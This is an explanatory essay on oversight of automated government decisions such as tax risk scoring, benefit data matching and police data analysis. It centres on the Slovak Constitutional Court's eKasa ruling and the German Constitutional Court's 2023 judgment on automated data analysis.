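# Effective oversight of automated government decisions: powers, money and tools of control

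## Automated government decisions and how they go wrong

Governments use software to evaluate people, for example to calculate the tax someone owes, check whether a family still qualifies for a benefit, or pick out visa applications that an official should read closely. Automated assessment is the general term for these uses, whether the software decides the case or only informs the official who does. Some programs use machine learning to derive their rules from past cases, but many are simpler and apply rules that people wrote.

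Agencies have good reasons to automate. Tax, benefit and immigration offices decide millions of cases a year, and doing this by hand is slow and uneven. Yee-Fui Ng's *Technology and Public Law* reports that the average wait for a social security hearing in the United States was over 605 days in 2017, and that 10,000 claimants died that year before theirs took place. Some American immigration adjudicators granted 3 per cent of claims, while others granted 88 per cent. Software applies the same rule to everybody. A well-built system also leaves a record that a reviewer can follow, as the British Supreme Court justice Lord Sales notes in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (2024). But automation introduces its own errors, which spread faster than a clerk's and are discovered in different ways. This changes the task of oversight, meaning the checks that are supposed to find faults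 in a system and get them corrected.

### From automatic decisions to risk scores

In a fully automated decision, such as some German income tax assessments, software produces the result and no official looks at the case. Section 155(4) of the German tax code lets tax offices issue, correct and revoke assessments exclusively by automated means, so long as nothing in the individual case calls for an official (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, *Germany*, 2026). In the state of Baden-Württemberg, 18 per cent of cases were handled this way in 2025, according to the finance ministry's answer in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Steuerverwaltung* (2026). The ministry said that a conventional risk management system sorts the returns, and that those it does not flag need no official. It was correcting members of the state parliament, who had understood that artificial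 intelligence was doing this work.

Other software makes a recommendation, and a person decides. When police use facial recognition, the program compares a face from a camera with stored images and proposes a match, and an officer decides whether to act on it. Risk scores have a more limited use, which is to choose whom to investigate. The British Department for Work and Pensions, for instance, has used an algorithm to select claims for universal credit, the main working-age benefit, for its staff to investigate.

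These uses are harder to separate than they look. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, compared its child benefit records with Home Office data on air passengers to find parents who had left the country and were still drawing the benefit. The comparison only selected people for an enquiry, but HMRC suspended payment as soon as it opened one. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. HMRC told the auditors that it had used no automated decision-making, since a member of staff made each suspension by hand. That may correctly describe the procedure, but the families' payments still stopped because of the match.

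The European Court of Justice has taken a similar view of private credit scoring, holding that a score from the German company Schufa is itself an automated decision if a bank's refusal of credit depends heavily on it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report one commentator's objection that the court gave up a test anyone can apply, whether a human took part, for one that is hard to prove, how much the score influenced the human. The objection has force, though a signature can be enough to satisfy the older test. The choice of test matters because legal safeguards tend to apply mainly to full automation. German administrative law generally allows full automation only where a specific provision permits it and the official would have had no discretion, but it places few limits on software that only assists officials. Outside tax, fully automated decisions are still rare in Germany, while assistive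 software is common.

### Error and abuse

An error is a result the agency would not want if it knew the facts. Abuse is using the system in a way the agency should not, even if every result is accurate.

Some errors start with wrong data. *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*, from the Belfast news outlet The Detail, describes a mother whom passenger data placed on a flight she had never checked in for. She was in hospital with sepsis at the time. Airlines send these details before departure, so a cancelled trip can look like a completed one.

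Other errors come from a wrong rule. Between 2013 and 2015 the US state of Michigan ran a program called MiDAS, which treated discrepancies in unemployment claims as evidence of fraud. The state later reviewed its findings. In 72 per cent of the reversed cases in which staff had played some part, the agency had averaged wages that employers report by the quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Averaging spreads the pay evenly over thirteen weeks, so a person who worked for six weeks and then lost the job seems to have been earning while on benefit.

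Automated systems can also produce wrong conclusions from correct data. Families in Northern Ireland flew out of Belfast, came home through Dublin and drove across the land border. The passenger data correctly showed a flight out and no flight back, so HMRC's matching flagged them as possible non-residents.

Abuse is harder to identify, because much depends on what the law permits. The law may, for example, let the state use data for a purpose other than the one it collected them for. HMRC had a statutory basis for using the passenger data under the Digital Economy Act. German law goes further. The University of Antwerp's *State of use of AI tax systems* notes that personal data may be reused to develop risk models, and infers that the tax administration may use anything the federal tax office holds. Where the law is this permissive, reuse that many people would object to is lawful, so an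 oversight body that checks only for legality will not flag it.

Critics have documented discrimination more than any other form of abuse. Ng cites tests in which facial recognition misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men. She also cites an investigation of COMPAS, a program that American courts use in sentencing. The investigation found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants, though its makers dispute this. Such cases involve both error and discrimination, since the mistakes fall mostly on one group.

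Secret profiling means scoring people without their knowledge, by criteria they cannot check. The universal credit algorithm comes close to this, as did a Home Office tool that gave visa applicants a risk rating. The department agreed to drop the tool in 2020 after campaigners attacked it as racist. Sales lists both as opaque and distinguishes three causes of opacity: an owner may conceal how a system works, only programmers may be able to read it, or it may be too complex for anyone to follow. Opacity makes it very hard to rule out abuse, though it does not prove that abuse has occurred.

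Error and abuse need different remedies. Better data and more testing reduce error but not abuse, and a more accurate profile can make an illegitimate use more effective.

### Why a software error differs from a clerk's error

A systemic error is a fault in the rule, model or data used to make decisions. In a computer program, such a fault harms everyone whose case triggers it until somebody intervenes, whereas a clerk who misreads a payslip harms one family. Offices without computers had systemic errors too, since a hundred clerks can follow one bad instruction, but some of them will probably notice that the results are absurd.

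Of 22,427 unemployment fraud findings that Michigan reviewed, 20,965 (93 per cent) involved no fraud, according to a union newspaper article, Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Australia's Robodebt welfare debt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits affair also repeated the same faults across many thousands of people.

The child benefit case shows how small the initial mistake can be. In a 2024 pilot, experienced HMRC staff first checked each person's payroll tax records and dropped anyone who was evidently still working in Britain. At a workshop in May 2025, staff decided to move this check to the end of the process because the temporary workers who would run the full scheme lacked the experience to do it. HMRC did not formally assess the risk. It noticed trouble around mid-October, yet the week beginning 20 October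 was its busiest, with 5,240 new enquiries. By April 2026 it had confirmed 38 per cent of the 23,794 cases as ineligible. Another 59 per cent had turned out to be eligible or had dropped out once HMRC restored the payroll check. That figure may be somewhat too high, because HMRC had by then begun to accept people's word over the telephone, but even in the pilot it was 46 per cent.

Repetition also has an advantage. Once an agency knows what the fault is, it can often correct all the affected cases together, which it could not do if clerks had made a separate mistake in each one. HMRC ran a simplified payroll check over the open enquiries and had automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November.

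However, someone must first discover the fault, and the people it harms are badly placed to do so. Ng observes that people often do not realise they are dealing with an automated system. In Michigan, the notices did not explain why the agency had found fraud, and some workers learned of the accusation only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds, according to the Michigan League for Public Policy, an advocacy group. The trade publication Government Technology reported that officials refused to say how or why the false accusations arose. Even a person with a full explanation sees only their own case, and Sales notes that bias against a group may be very difficult to detect until a system has made enough decisions for a pattern to appear.

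### What appeals leave standing

The traditional remedy for a wrong decision is an appeal. Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, compared a range of legal systems and found none that exempts automated decisions from judicial review. But a hypothetical example suggests that appeals expose few of a system's errors.

Suppose an agency makes 1,000,000 decisions and gets 2 per cent of them, or 20,000, wrong. If 5 per cent of the people wronged appeal, and 60 per cent of those 1,000 appeals succeed, 600 errors are corrected and 19,400 stand.

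These numbers are invented, but the calculation applies generally. The share of errors that appeals correct is the share of wronged people who appeal multiplied by the share of those appeals that succeed, which here is 0.05 × 0.6, or 3 per cent. Better tribunals would change little, because 19,000 errors would remain even if every appeal succeeded. More appeals would help more, but even if 20 per cent of wronged people appealed and 60 per cent of them won, 17,600 errors would remain. The agency sees only 600 reversals in a million decisions, which suggests an error rate of 0.06 per cent when the true rate is 2 per cent. It also counts the 400 wronged people who lost their appeals as cases it got right.

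Real figures for the share of wronged people who appeal are hard to find. In the child benefit case, HMRC at first found about 9,500 claimants ineligible, and by April 2026 it had reopened 507 of those cases because the claimants asked it to reconsider. That is about 5 per cent, but it resembles the example partly by luck, because many of the 9,500 were presumably ineligible and the 507 leave out any requests that HMRC had already dealt with. The complaint figures for child benefit are more telling, as they did not rise during the episode. By April 2026 HMRC had paid compensation to 51 people, £3,200 in all. Telephone calls did rise, from 403 in the week beginning 22 September to 3,205 in the week beginning 27 October. An agency that monitored only appeals and complaints would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

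Appeals can be useful without reaching every error. If 600 successful appeals share one cause, they are strong evidence of a systemic error, and a single judgment against the rule could in principle put right all 20,000 cases. But somebody has to notice the common cause, and the agency has to reopen cases that nobody contested. Courts are not well set up for either task. Sales points out that the Administrative Court in England has no formal process for examining together the claims that arise from one algorithm, and that claimants normally have at most three months to bring a case, which leaves very little time to gather evidence about an opaque system. Appeals can therefore correct individual cases and provide evidence of wider errors, but the decisions that nobody appeals need some other check.

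### Layers of oversight

Most systems have several such checks, at least on paper. A legislature, a court or a responsible official approves the system before use. During use, an official may check individual results before or after they take effect, and the agency monitors its own performance. Oversight bodies outside the agency, such as data protection authorities, ombudsmen and audit offices, can examine the system as a whole. Courts usually act last, and often late. Michigan stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015, but the people it had accused did not obtain their $20 million settlement until January 2023.

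Formal oversight exists in law or on an organisation chart, whatever it does in practice. Effective oversight can find errors and abuse and make the agency change what it does. HMRC had a good deal of formal oversight. A cross-government board approved the use of the passenger data, but its remit covered only data sharing, and nobody had to tell it when the payroll check was moved. Officials made every suspension by hand. Managers tracked the number of ineligible claims and the losses prevented, but did not directly measure what happened to eligible families. The National Audit Office credits HMRC with changing course within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble, but those signs came from claimants' phone calls and members of parliament after the formal checks had missed the problem.

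In 2021, the Slovak Constitutional Court ruled on eKasa, a system of online cash registers, and held that good independent oversight requires sufficient powers, financial resources and tools of control.

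## The Slovak ruling that oversight needs powers, money and tools

Under eKasa, Slovak shops report their sales to the tax authority's central database. Cash registers send each receipt in real time, including the seller's tax number and the goods, quantity, price, time and place of the sale. The government wanted to recover value added tax (VAT) that sellers avoided by not recording sales, and parliament added the system to the cash register law in 2018.

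In September 2019, 33 members of parliament challenged two of the items in that transmission: the seller's tax number and a "unique identifier of the buyer". The identifier could be any number or string of characters that a customer presented before the seller recorded the sale, such as a loyalty card number. The members argued that receipts linked to a person can reveal illness, religion and intimate habits, and that the state could combine them with its other records into an excessively precise profile. None of the challenged provisions concerned scoring businesses for tax risk, which the case is now best known for.

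The Slovak Constitutional Court (Ústavný súd Slovenskej republiky) decided case PL. ÚS 25/2019 on 10 November 2021. The judgment's Slovak title is *Nález Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky* (2021).

### The buyer's identifier and the seller's number

The court rejected the government's arguments that customers gave the buyer's identifier voluntarily and that it was not personal data. A seller who received an identifier had to pass it on or face a fine, whatever the customer wanted, and the tax authority admitted that it did not check for consent. Even a card number that looked anonymous did not hide the customer's identity, because tax officials could ask the seller whose card it was.

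The deciding issue, though, was the purpose of collecting the data. The tax authority spoke of a future online zone where customers could see their spending, but no such zone existed. The court held that the state cannot collect data merely because it may need them one day. The Data Protection Office had told the court in July 2020 that it saw no connection between the identifier and the fight against unreported sales.

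The court upheld the collection of the seller's number. The state issues that number for tax purposes, and a database of receipts would be of little use if officials could not tell who had issued them. Even so, the court classed the data collection as a serious interference with sellers' privacy. The receipts show when a shop opens, how many tills it runs and how much its customers usually spend, and the tax authority planned to keep them for ten years. The court could not decide whether all this was proportionate, because the members of parliament had not challenged the other items on the receipt. It could only ask whether the law protected the data against misuse, which required knowing what the tax authority did with them.

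The tax authority described four uses. The public could verify receipts, sellers could view their own, and selected staff could look up receipts in a central register. The fourth use was analysis, in which staff with access to everything linked the receipts with other databases and rated how risky each business was, to inform inspections.

### A test from two cases about telephone data

To judge the protection against misuse, the court looked to its earlier decisions. In PL. ÚS 10/2014, on telephone traffic and location data, it had recognised a right to informational self-determination, roughly a person's right to a say in what the state gathers about them and does with it. Any limit on that right had to be clear and proportionate and come with strong guarantees against misuse.

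The list of guarantees comes from PL. ÚS 13/2020. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, parliament obliged telephone companies to retain identification and location data on practically everyone, and to hand the data to the Public Health Authority on a reasoned written request. On 13 May 2020, according to the English summary by the Constitutional Court of the Slovak Republic, the judges suspended a provision that allowed "identification of users for the purposes of life and health", because nobody could predict how officials would apply such a vague phrase. The companies could still collect data to work out whom to notify about health measures, but the judges suspended the authority's access to those data too, since the companies could send the messages themselves.

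The required guarantees were these:

- The state uses a sensitive source only where a less sensitive one will not do.
- The law clearly defines the purpose.
- A court or another independent authority provides good supervision.
- The data are secure.
- The state erases them after a certain time.
- It informs the people concerned.

This was an interim decision, so the court had to settle only whether to hear the case and what to suspend in the meantime. It put off the full proportionality test. In its final judgment in eKasa, the court applied the same guarantees to tax data. It also had to address the risk that an authority will draw wrong conclusions from records it holds lawfully, which access rules do not prevent.

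### Access inside and outside the tax authority

The tax authority told the court that it had taken no special measures to protect eKasa data and had not done an impact assessment, which is a written analysis of how a system may affect people, completed before the system is used. No body was specifically responsible for overseeing eKasa.

The court nevertheless concluded, in paragraph 104, that general law was enough to allow good supervision of the tax authority's internal use of the data. The authority had to log each time its staff accessed the data and keep the logs for five years, and the Data Protection Office could inspect them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, required an impact assessment, and the people affected could request a copy under freedom of information law.

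The court reached the opposite result for other state bodies in paragraph 105. Once receipts leave the tax authority, nobody logs who reads them, so the Data Protection Office has no access records to check. A law that orders such sharing must therefore set up independent supervision itself. No law did, so the tax authority could not share the data. It could also use the data only to enforce the cash register law and not, for example, to check whether shops obeyed the ban on trading on public holidays.

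Paragraph 104 is generous, because one of the guarantees the court relied on was a duty that the tax authority had just admitted neglecting. The court also did not address whether the Data Protection Office had ever inspected the logs or had the staff to do so. It accepted formal oversight here. But the court was reviewing a statute, and an agency that ignores an adequate duty does not make the statute unconstitutional. An access log also suits the kind of misuse in question, because if an official looks up a competitor's takings to help a relative, the log will contain the official's name and the time.

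### Why scoring needs its own law

The court discusses risk scoring from paragraph 118, using the term "automated assessment" for matching a person's data with criteria, models or other databases. In paragraph 120 it held that assessing people this way, based on blanket data collection, interferes with their rights even if nothing happens to them afterwards. The state exercises power over people by watching and rating them, and people who know this feel observed. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had reasoned similarly about automatic checks of car number plates.

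The court's rule therefore applied even when an official made the final decision. The Slovak software assigned a risk to each business, and the court considered that enough for the rule to apply, although officials chose which businesses to inspect. HMRC told its auditors that staff had suspended each child benefit payment by hand, but that answer would not have helped it under this rule.

A commentary from the University of Antwerp explains why the wider test matters in tax. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. But people take several steps between a risk score and a tax audit, such as setting priorities and drafting an audit plan. Even if these steps are inconsequential, they take the process outside Article 22.

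The Slovak constitution requires a statute for assessment because assessment is an interference, and the statute must be specific enough for people to foresee when the state will assess them. The cash register law permitted use of the data for the law's own purposes and did not mention scoring. The court called this a "silent law" (*mlčiaci zákon*) and held that such a law cannot be the basis for automated assessment. A manager's decision to start scoring cannot replace a statute, because scoring needs public debate during the legislative process.

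There was also a practical reason. When parliament has not explicitly approved a system, it has usually not provided for anyone to supervise it, and the officials who receive the scores often correct them too little or not at all.

Even with a statute, the assessment must be proportionate. Automation may save public money, but in the court's view this does not justify using it wherever it is technically possible and useful. A good reason for collecting data also does not automatically justify reusing them for another purpose. If the state assesses everybody rather than a limited group of suspects, parliament must consider whether the benefit outweighs the general feeling of surveillance.

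This scope is arguably very broad. Even a spreadsheet that sorts businesses by turnover matches data with a criterion, and tax offices have always had to choose whom to inspect. Ordinary administration would become very slow if every such list needed its own act of parliament. The court partly addressed this problem by accepting that general legislation on public administration could provide the legal basis, and by requiring stronger safeguards for riskier and more complex systems. It is still unclear where the lower limit lies.

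The court also ruled without knowing how the scoring worked. It considered those details unnecessary because no law permitted the system anyway. The ruling therefore concerns what must be in place before anyone can check the scores for inaccuracy or bias, and is not evidence that the Slovak scores had either.

### Safeguards for one person and for everyone

If parliament permits scoring, it must ensure that the criteria, models and linked databases are up to date, reliable and non-discriminatory. The court set out three kinds of safeguard for this purpose: transparency, protection of the individual and collective supervision.

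Transparency means people can find out, for instance from a public register or a notice, that a system assesses them, to what extent and with what effect. The impact assessment has to cover the system's effect on human rights as a whole, which is more than the GDPR usually requires. It should record which steps software performs and which a person does, how the agency tested its data and models, and what less intrusive alternatives it had. An agency that buys its software must be just as open and cannot cite the supplier's trade secrets as a reason to withhold this information.

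To protect individuals, the state must give them effective and accessible ways to contest errors before an independent body. The court let parliament choose the means, which could be an appeal, a right to correct the input data or the criteria, access to the logic of the decision, or a fresh assessment by a human. The court also cited Opinion 1/15 of the EU Court of Justice, on air passenger data, under which a person must examine each automated match before it can harm anyone.

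Collective supervision is meant to catch the faults that individual remedies miss. The court observed in paragraph 136 that data protection law works by protecting individual rights, and that it cannot be an individual's task to keep correcting systematic problems of public administration through their own case. Because appeals leave most errors uncorrected, someone has to examine the whole system, both before the agency introduces it and while it is running. The court suggested doing this through independent state institutions, certification, civil society and universities.

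Paragraph 137 gives more detail on such an examination. The overseers must be able to assess the quality of the system and its components, and how often it goes wrong. The court listed means such as audits, checks on a sample of decisions, reports and statistics. The more complex the system, the deeper the examination has to go. Officials who work with the system must demonstrably know its weak and blind spots, because not knowing them can itself cause errors. The agency must also document and log its use of the system, which helps the overseers and anyone who wants to enforce their own rights.

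The limits of access logs explain the difference between paragraphs 104 and 136. With these logs, a data protection authority can catch an official who reads data he should not. But the logs would not reveal that a model wrongly rates seasonal cafés as risky because their takings collapse every October, since each access to the data may be proper. To find that error, somebody has to compare the scores with inspection results across many businesses.

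### Paragraph 139

An overseer can do its work and still achieve nothing if the authority is free to ignore its findings. In paragraph 139, the court therefore required that the safeguards be capable of changing the authority's conduct. It added that good independent oversight is impossible without sufficient powers, financial resources and tools of control.

The legal scholar Martin Husovec published an English summary of the ruling on husovec.eu, *The Slovak Constitutional Court on Risk Profiling and Automated Decision-Making*, with a machine translation of the main paragraphs. In the English version, the first condition is "sufficient authorization", which sounds like permission to run the system. The original text from Ústavný súd Slovenskej republiky uses *udelenie oprávnení*, the granting of powers, and the overseer needs those powers. The court uses a different word, *autorizácia*,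 for legal approval of automated decisions, as in paragraph 140 on the GDPR.

The mistranslation changes what a government would have to do. If the condition were authorisation, parliament could meet it by approving a scoring system in proper legal form, even if it gave the overseer no right to inspect the model, demand data or order a correction. The Slovak grammar also allows a broader reading, under which whoever creates an overseer would have to give it money and tools as well as powers.

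The court presented the sentence as something it had stressed in the past. But in paragraph 96, where it defines good supervision with reference to PL. ÚS 13/2020, it names only powers and tools of control. It mentions money only in paragraph 139, without a citation. The addition is sensible, because examining a complex model takes specialists and time, and an office that cannot pay for them will get little from a right to see the model. The court's rule that control must go deeper as systems become more complex implies that the budget should grow as well, but the court set no standard for how much money is sufficient.

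The ruling was more exact about powers. If an agency cannot quickly correct errors or explain discriminatory effects, a state body or a court must be able to order it to put them right. Under this wording, the agency's failure to explain is enough for an order, so the overseer does not have to prove why a system treats one group worse than another.

In the extreme case, it must also be possible to order the agency to stop using the system in its problematic form. This wording would still allow the agency to use a repaired version. The court did not specify who should be able to give this order, or how soon an agency must make corrections for them to count as quick.

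### What the court decided

The formal result was much narrower than the reasoning. In the operative part of the judgment, the court struck down the clause on the buyer's identifier and rejected the rest of the petition, so the other provisions stayed in force.

The court discusses risk scoring only in the reasons for its ruling. It left the cash register law in force by interpreting it in conformity with the constitution. Under that interpretation, the law does not allow the tax authority to use eKasa data for automated assessment. If parliament wants such assessment, it must pass a law that includes the safeguards.

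The court left eKasa running and never mentioned a tax model called AIS-R by name, but some accounts of the case go further. The University of Antwerp reports that the court found the use of eKasa itself incompatible with the constitution. The Slovak legal scholar Jančát (2025), in *Automation of Processes in Public Administration in Selected Member States*, describes both eKasa and AIS-R as incompatible with the constitution.

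The two parts of the ruling also differed in practical force. The clause on the buyer's identifier lost effect as soon as the judgment appeared in the law gazette, and the constitution gave the legislature six months to correct the text. There was no deadline for scoring, since parliament is free never to permit it. But the court did not order the tax authority to switch anything off or assign anyone to check that the scoring had ended. It therefore left compliance to the agency that ran the system, even though it had insisted on a power to stop such systems.

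### Slovakia since the ruling

According to the University of Antwerp, AIS-R is a machine learning model that uses eKasa and other data to predict the risk of VAT fraud for individual businesses. The tax administration introduced it by managerial decision, without a basis in statute, an arrangement the court had rejected.

In 2025, four years after the judgment, Jančát still listed AIS-R among the tools the Slovak administration was using. His list does not show whether the model still used eKasa receipts. If it did, and parliament had passed no new law to allow this, the tax authority was doing what the court had ruled out. If it had switched to other personal data, the objection to silent laws would still apply. Jančát also found that Slovak law provided for no fully automated administrative procedure, although a 2019 national strategy envisaged automated evaluation of cases and applications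 by 2030. He attributes this to a passive legislature.

Slovakia has been preparing a law on the supervision of artificial intelligence. *Umelá inteligencia v správnom práve* (Jakab and Janičková, 2026), published in June 2026, includes a chapter by Matej Horvat and Zuzana Hamuľáková on a bill for organising state administration in this field. The bill was still a draft, according to the chapter's title. Such a law can settle who the overseer is. Scoring businesses would also require an explicit provision permitting it, and the overseer would need the money and tools to examine the scoring.

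Parliament has meanwhile replaced the cash register law. The new act, Zbierka zákonov's *Zákon o evidencii tržieb a o zmene a doplnení niektorých zákonov* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. Section 9 lists the data that cash registers must "at least" send to the tax authority, and the buyer's identifier is not among them. A seller may process a customer's email address to send an electronic receipt, but only for as long as this takes. The list covers what the state collects from sellers, so it cannot meet the court's demands on scoring, which concern what the state does with the data afterwards.

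The same act sets strict rules for the software in sellers' cash registers. Before anyone may sell such a program, its maker must submit test results, a manual and a functional specification to the tax authority's head office, which then has 90 days to decide on certification. A certificate lasts at most five years. The maker must report and describe every update within 15 days, and the office checks whether the changes affect the requirements. Makers who fail to report lose the certificate, and sellers then have 30 days to stop using the program. The court wanted much the same controls for the state's own assessment software: tests before use, a record of changes and a power to order a stop.

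## Approval before a system is used

The Slovak court required a statute for risk scoring, but authorities other than parliament can also give approval. A minister or agency head can approve a system, a judge can permit a single search, and a senior police officer can allow cameras to run at a particular place on a particular day. A parliament grants a power that officials may use thousands of times, so it needs to know which data the software will draw on and what the software may do with them. A judge or senior officer decides on a single use and needs to know the facts that are supposed to justify it.

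Any approver can end up approving a system it is in no position to refuse because the system is already in use. The police in the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, an analysis platform made by the American company Palantir, in 2017, and the state parliament passed a law for it in 2018. Voting against the law would have taken a working tool away from detectives. Bavaria's police used their version, VeRA, for at least a year without any legal basis, according to *Information and resources on automated data analysis* by the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil rights organisation that has brought several of the German court cases on this software.

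Approval can also become a formality when members of parliament do not know what a platform does, because they can still cast a valid vote for it. Nicklas (2026), in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht*, points out that a German government answers to parliament for what its departments do, and that this requires parliament to know enough about the software those departments use. He warns that this accountability could become empty.

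Approving each use separately has a different weakness: there may be too many uses to review properly. Hesse's police used their platform in around 14,000 cases a year. If a judge had to approve each one and spent half an hour on it, that would take 7,000 hours a year, roughly the work of four full-time judges. A state could afford this, but half an hour may not be enough to understand a complicated search. The German federal government has proposed letting criminal investigators analyse data in this way without a judge's approval. *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall* (Brüning, 2026) criticises the draft for this and for setting the threshold for use too low.

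### The German ruling on police data

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (16 February 2023) gives the fullest judicial account of what a parliament must settle in advance. The judgment concerned the police laws of Hesse and Hamburg, which had almost the same wording. Both laws let police link previously separate databases and search them together, either to avert a danger or, much earlier, as a precaution against serious crimes that someone might commit.

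Hesse had argued that police were missing signs of planned crimes because their records were in unconnected systems. It cited the National Socialist Underground (NSU), a neo-Nazi group whose murders across Germany had exposed how poorly information was shared. Its platform, hessenDATA, drew automatically on three police databases. It also used telephone traffic data, the contents of seized mobile phones and messages between police stations. At the hearing, the interior ministry said that 2,099 people had access to the platform. Of the 14,000 cases a year, 12,000 relied on the precautionary power. Hamburg had never used its law.

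The court accepted that such analysis can be justified and that searching by hand would not work as well. It objected to combining a very broad tool with a very low threshold for using it. One of the three databases recorded nearly everything the police dealt with, including traffic accidents, so it held data on witnesses, victims and people who had reported a crime. The software could connect these people to a suspect, and officers might then investigate them although they had done nothing to prompt this.

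The court therefore held that the more a law allows the software to do, the stronger the reason police need before they use it.

| What the law allows | What police need before an analysis |
|---|---|
| Wide choice of data and methods | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
| Data and methods that the law itself has narrowed considerably | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of at least considerable weight, or a particularly weighty interest with a less definite danger |
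| Nothing that officers could not realistically have found out by hand, only more slowly, or a search for dangerous places that produces no information about people | Compliance with the ordinary rules on reusing data for the purpose for which police hold them |

An identifiable danger (*konkretisierte Gefahr*) requires specific facts that indicate at least what kind of incident might happen, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and that it involves particular people whom police know enough about to aim the measure at them. General experience, such as that burglars tend to burgle again, is not enough.

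Both precautionary powers fell far short of this. The court declared Hamburg's void and let Hesse's continue until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under stricter conditions. The powers to avert a danger remained in force because the complainants had not sufficiently shown how these powers could violate their rights.

### What parliament must write down

A parliament that wants police to analyse data before there is an identifiable danger must restrict the tool and set the essential restrictions in the statute.

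The statute must specify which datasets may enter the platform and how far police may add them automatically. If it does not list the datasets exhaustively, it must at least provide for published criteria. It must exclude anything police obtained by bugging homes or secretly searching computers. Data from other serious intrusions may enter a precautionary analysis only if they offer a specific lead on a comparably serious danger. Police must label or separate such data beforehand, because checking their origin after an analysis has run is too late. Unless the law restricts the data very tightly, it must also limit access to qualified officers, and the platform must enforce this access limit technically.

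The statute must explicitly rule out self-learning systems and set basic limits on how much the software does by itself. It is not enough for the police to configure the platform to perform only simple comparisons. The law must also require that officers search only for terms taken from a real case, or that the software never rate how dangerous a person is, if parliament wants the court to treat the system as only mildly intrusive for those reasons.

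The court judged both laws by what they permitted. The state governments argued that police did not use the full range of the powers, did not intend to, and could not do so with existing technology. The court considered this irrelevant because technology improves and the laws would still permit the full range of uses. Hamburg's parliament had tried to exclude self-learning software by replacing the word "analysis" with "interpretation". This also failed, because the new word did not make clear what was forbidden.

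This demanding way of reading a statute matches what a parliament does when it votes. Members approve a text, and the text covers every use that fits its wording, including uses nobody mentioned in the debate. The reading can still seem unfair to a police force that behaves with restraint.

The court allowed parliament to leave details to the police when they are too technical or change too often for legislation, provided that the statute obliges the police to put their criteria into general rules, document them reliably and publish them. It argued for publication because people usually do not know that police have analysed their data, so they do not sue, and the administrative courts never get the cases through which they would normally clarify a vague law. Published criteria partly make up for this because they bind the police and allow a data protection officer to check the actual searches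 against them.

### Safeguards in law and in practice

Hesse and Hamburg pointed to their existing safeguards. The court asked at the hearing how these worked, and the states' answers did not help their case.

Both had a legal duty to label data by origin, which would have allowed the software to keep sensitive material out. Both laws also contained exemptions, which the police used broadly. Everyone who addressed the matter at the hearing said the data were not being labelled in practice. For the large case management database, labelling was not even possible. The court therefore gave the duty little weight when it assessed how deeply the analysis intruded on people's lives.

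The rule that police may reuse data only for a suitable purpose was no more effective, because it was applied in a way that excluded nothing. The court asked the Hessian interior ministry how officers ensured that a given record offered a specific lead. The ministry answered that, from a criminologist's point of view, one could never rule out that a record might matter. It added that nobody in the case management system was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because being recorded there made a person involved. The federal data protection commissioner said that one query for the phones near a mast delivers around 100,000 pieces of data, and his Hessian counterpart said that two years of such queries were accessible.

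Police in Hesse used sensible controls that no law required. They gave different groups of users different access rights, left telephone traffic data out of precautionary analyses, and checked before every analysis that the legal conditions were met. They also started only from a crime that had already happened or that they had factual grounds to suspect. The court thought some of these controls could be a starting point for a new law, but held that the state had to put them into a clear legal framework before they could count as safeguards.

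In the British child benefit case, no rule stopped HMRC's staff from postponing the payroll check. If published criteria had included the check, staff would have had to change the criteria before postponing it, and someone outside the department might have asked about the change.

Unwritten practice is also hard to examine. Police in Hesse said they looked closely at each crime before predicting that similar ones would follow, but for certain types of crime they turned out to assume this every time. The court could not investigate the contradiction further because the police had not publicly documented their practice.

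The Slovak court had been more lenient about neglected duties, but it considered only whether the law provided for supervision. In Germany the issue at this point was whether certain safeguards made the intrusion less severe, which they could not do if nobody carried out the duties involved.

The Federal Constitutional Court imposed its own conditions on Hesse for the transition period. Police needed specific facts suggesting that a particularly serious crime had already occurred, and they had to expect similar crimes that would endanger life or the security of the state. They had to explain in writing, case by case, why these conditions were met and why the data were suitable. They could not use data from telephone surveillance, informants or similarly intrusive sources. The court chose these conditions over voiding the law because the power might be important for police work, according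 to its press release, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023).

The judges said that oversight must be well designed, and that it can take the form of random checks shared between data protection officers inside and outside the police. They did not decide whether Hesse and Hamburg had enough oversight, because that part of the complaints was inadmissible.

### New laws since 2023

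The ruling led to more police data analysis. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes a wave of federal and state legislation, well beyond the two states that had to act. It places the judgment in a series of almost three dozen in which the court reviewed the security authorities' information powers and asked for corrections without rejecting the powers themselves. Lawmakers can read such a judgment as instructions for correcting the law.

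Many legislatures have followed the constitutional court reluctantly. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find it hard to understand why legislatures make so little use of the options the court gave them, above all the choice of data. A submission (*Stellungnahme*) to the Berlin state parliament criticises legislatures more broadly for leaving the development of security law to the court and mostly copying its limits into the text afterwards. This weakens approval by statute considerably, because a parliament is supposed to decide how much surveillance it wants, and copying the outer limit from a judgment avoids that decision.

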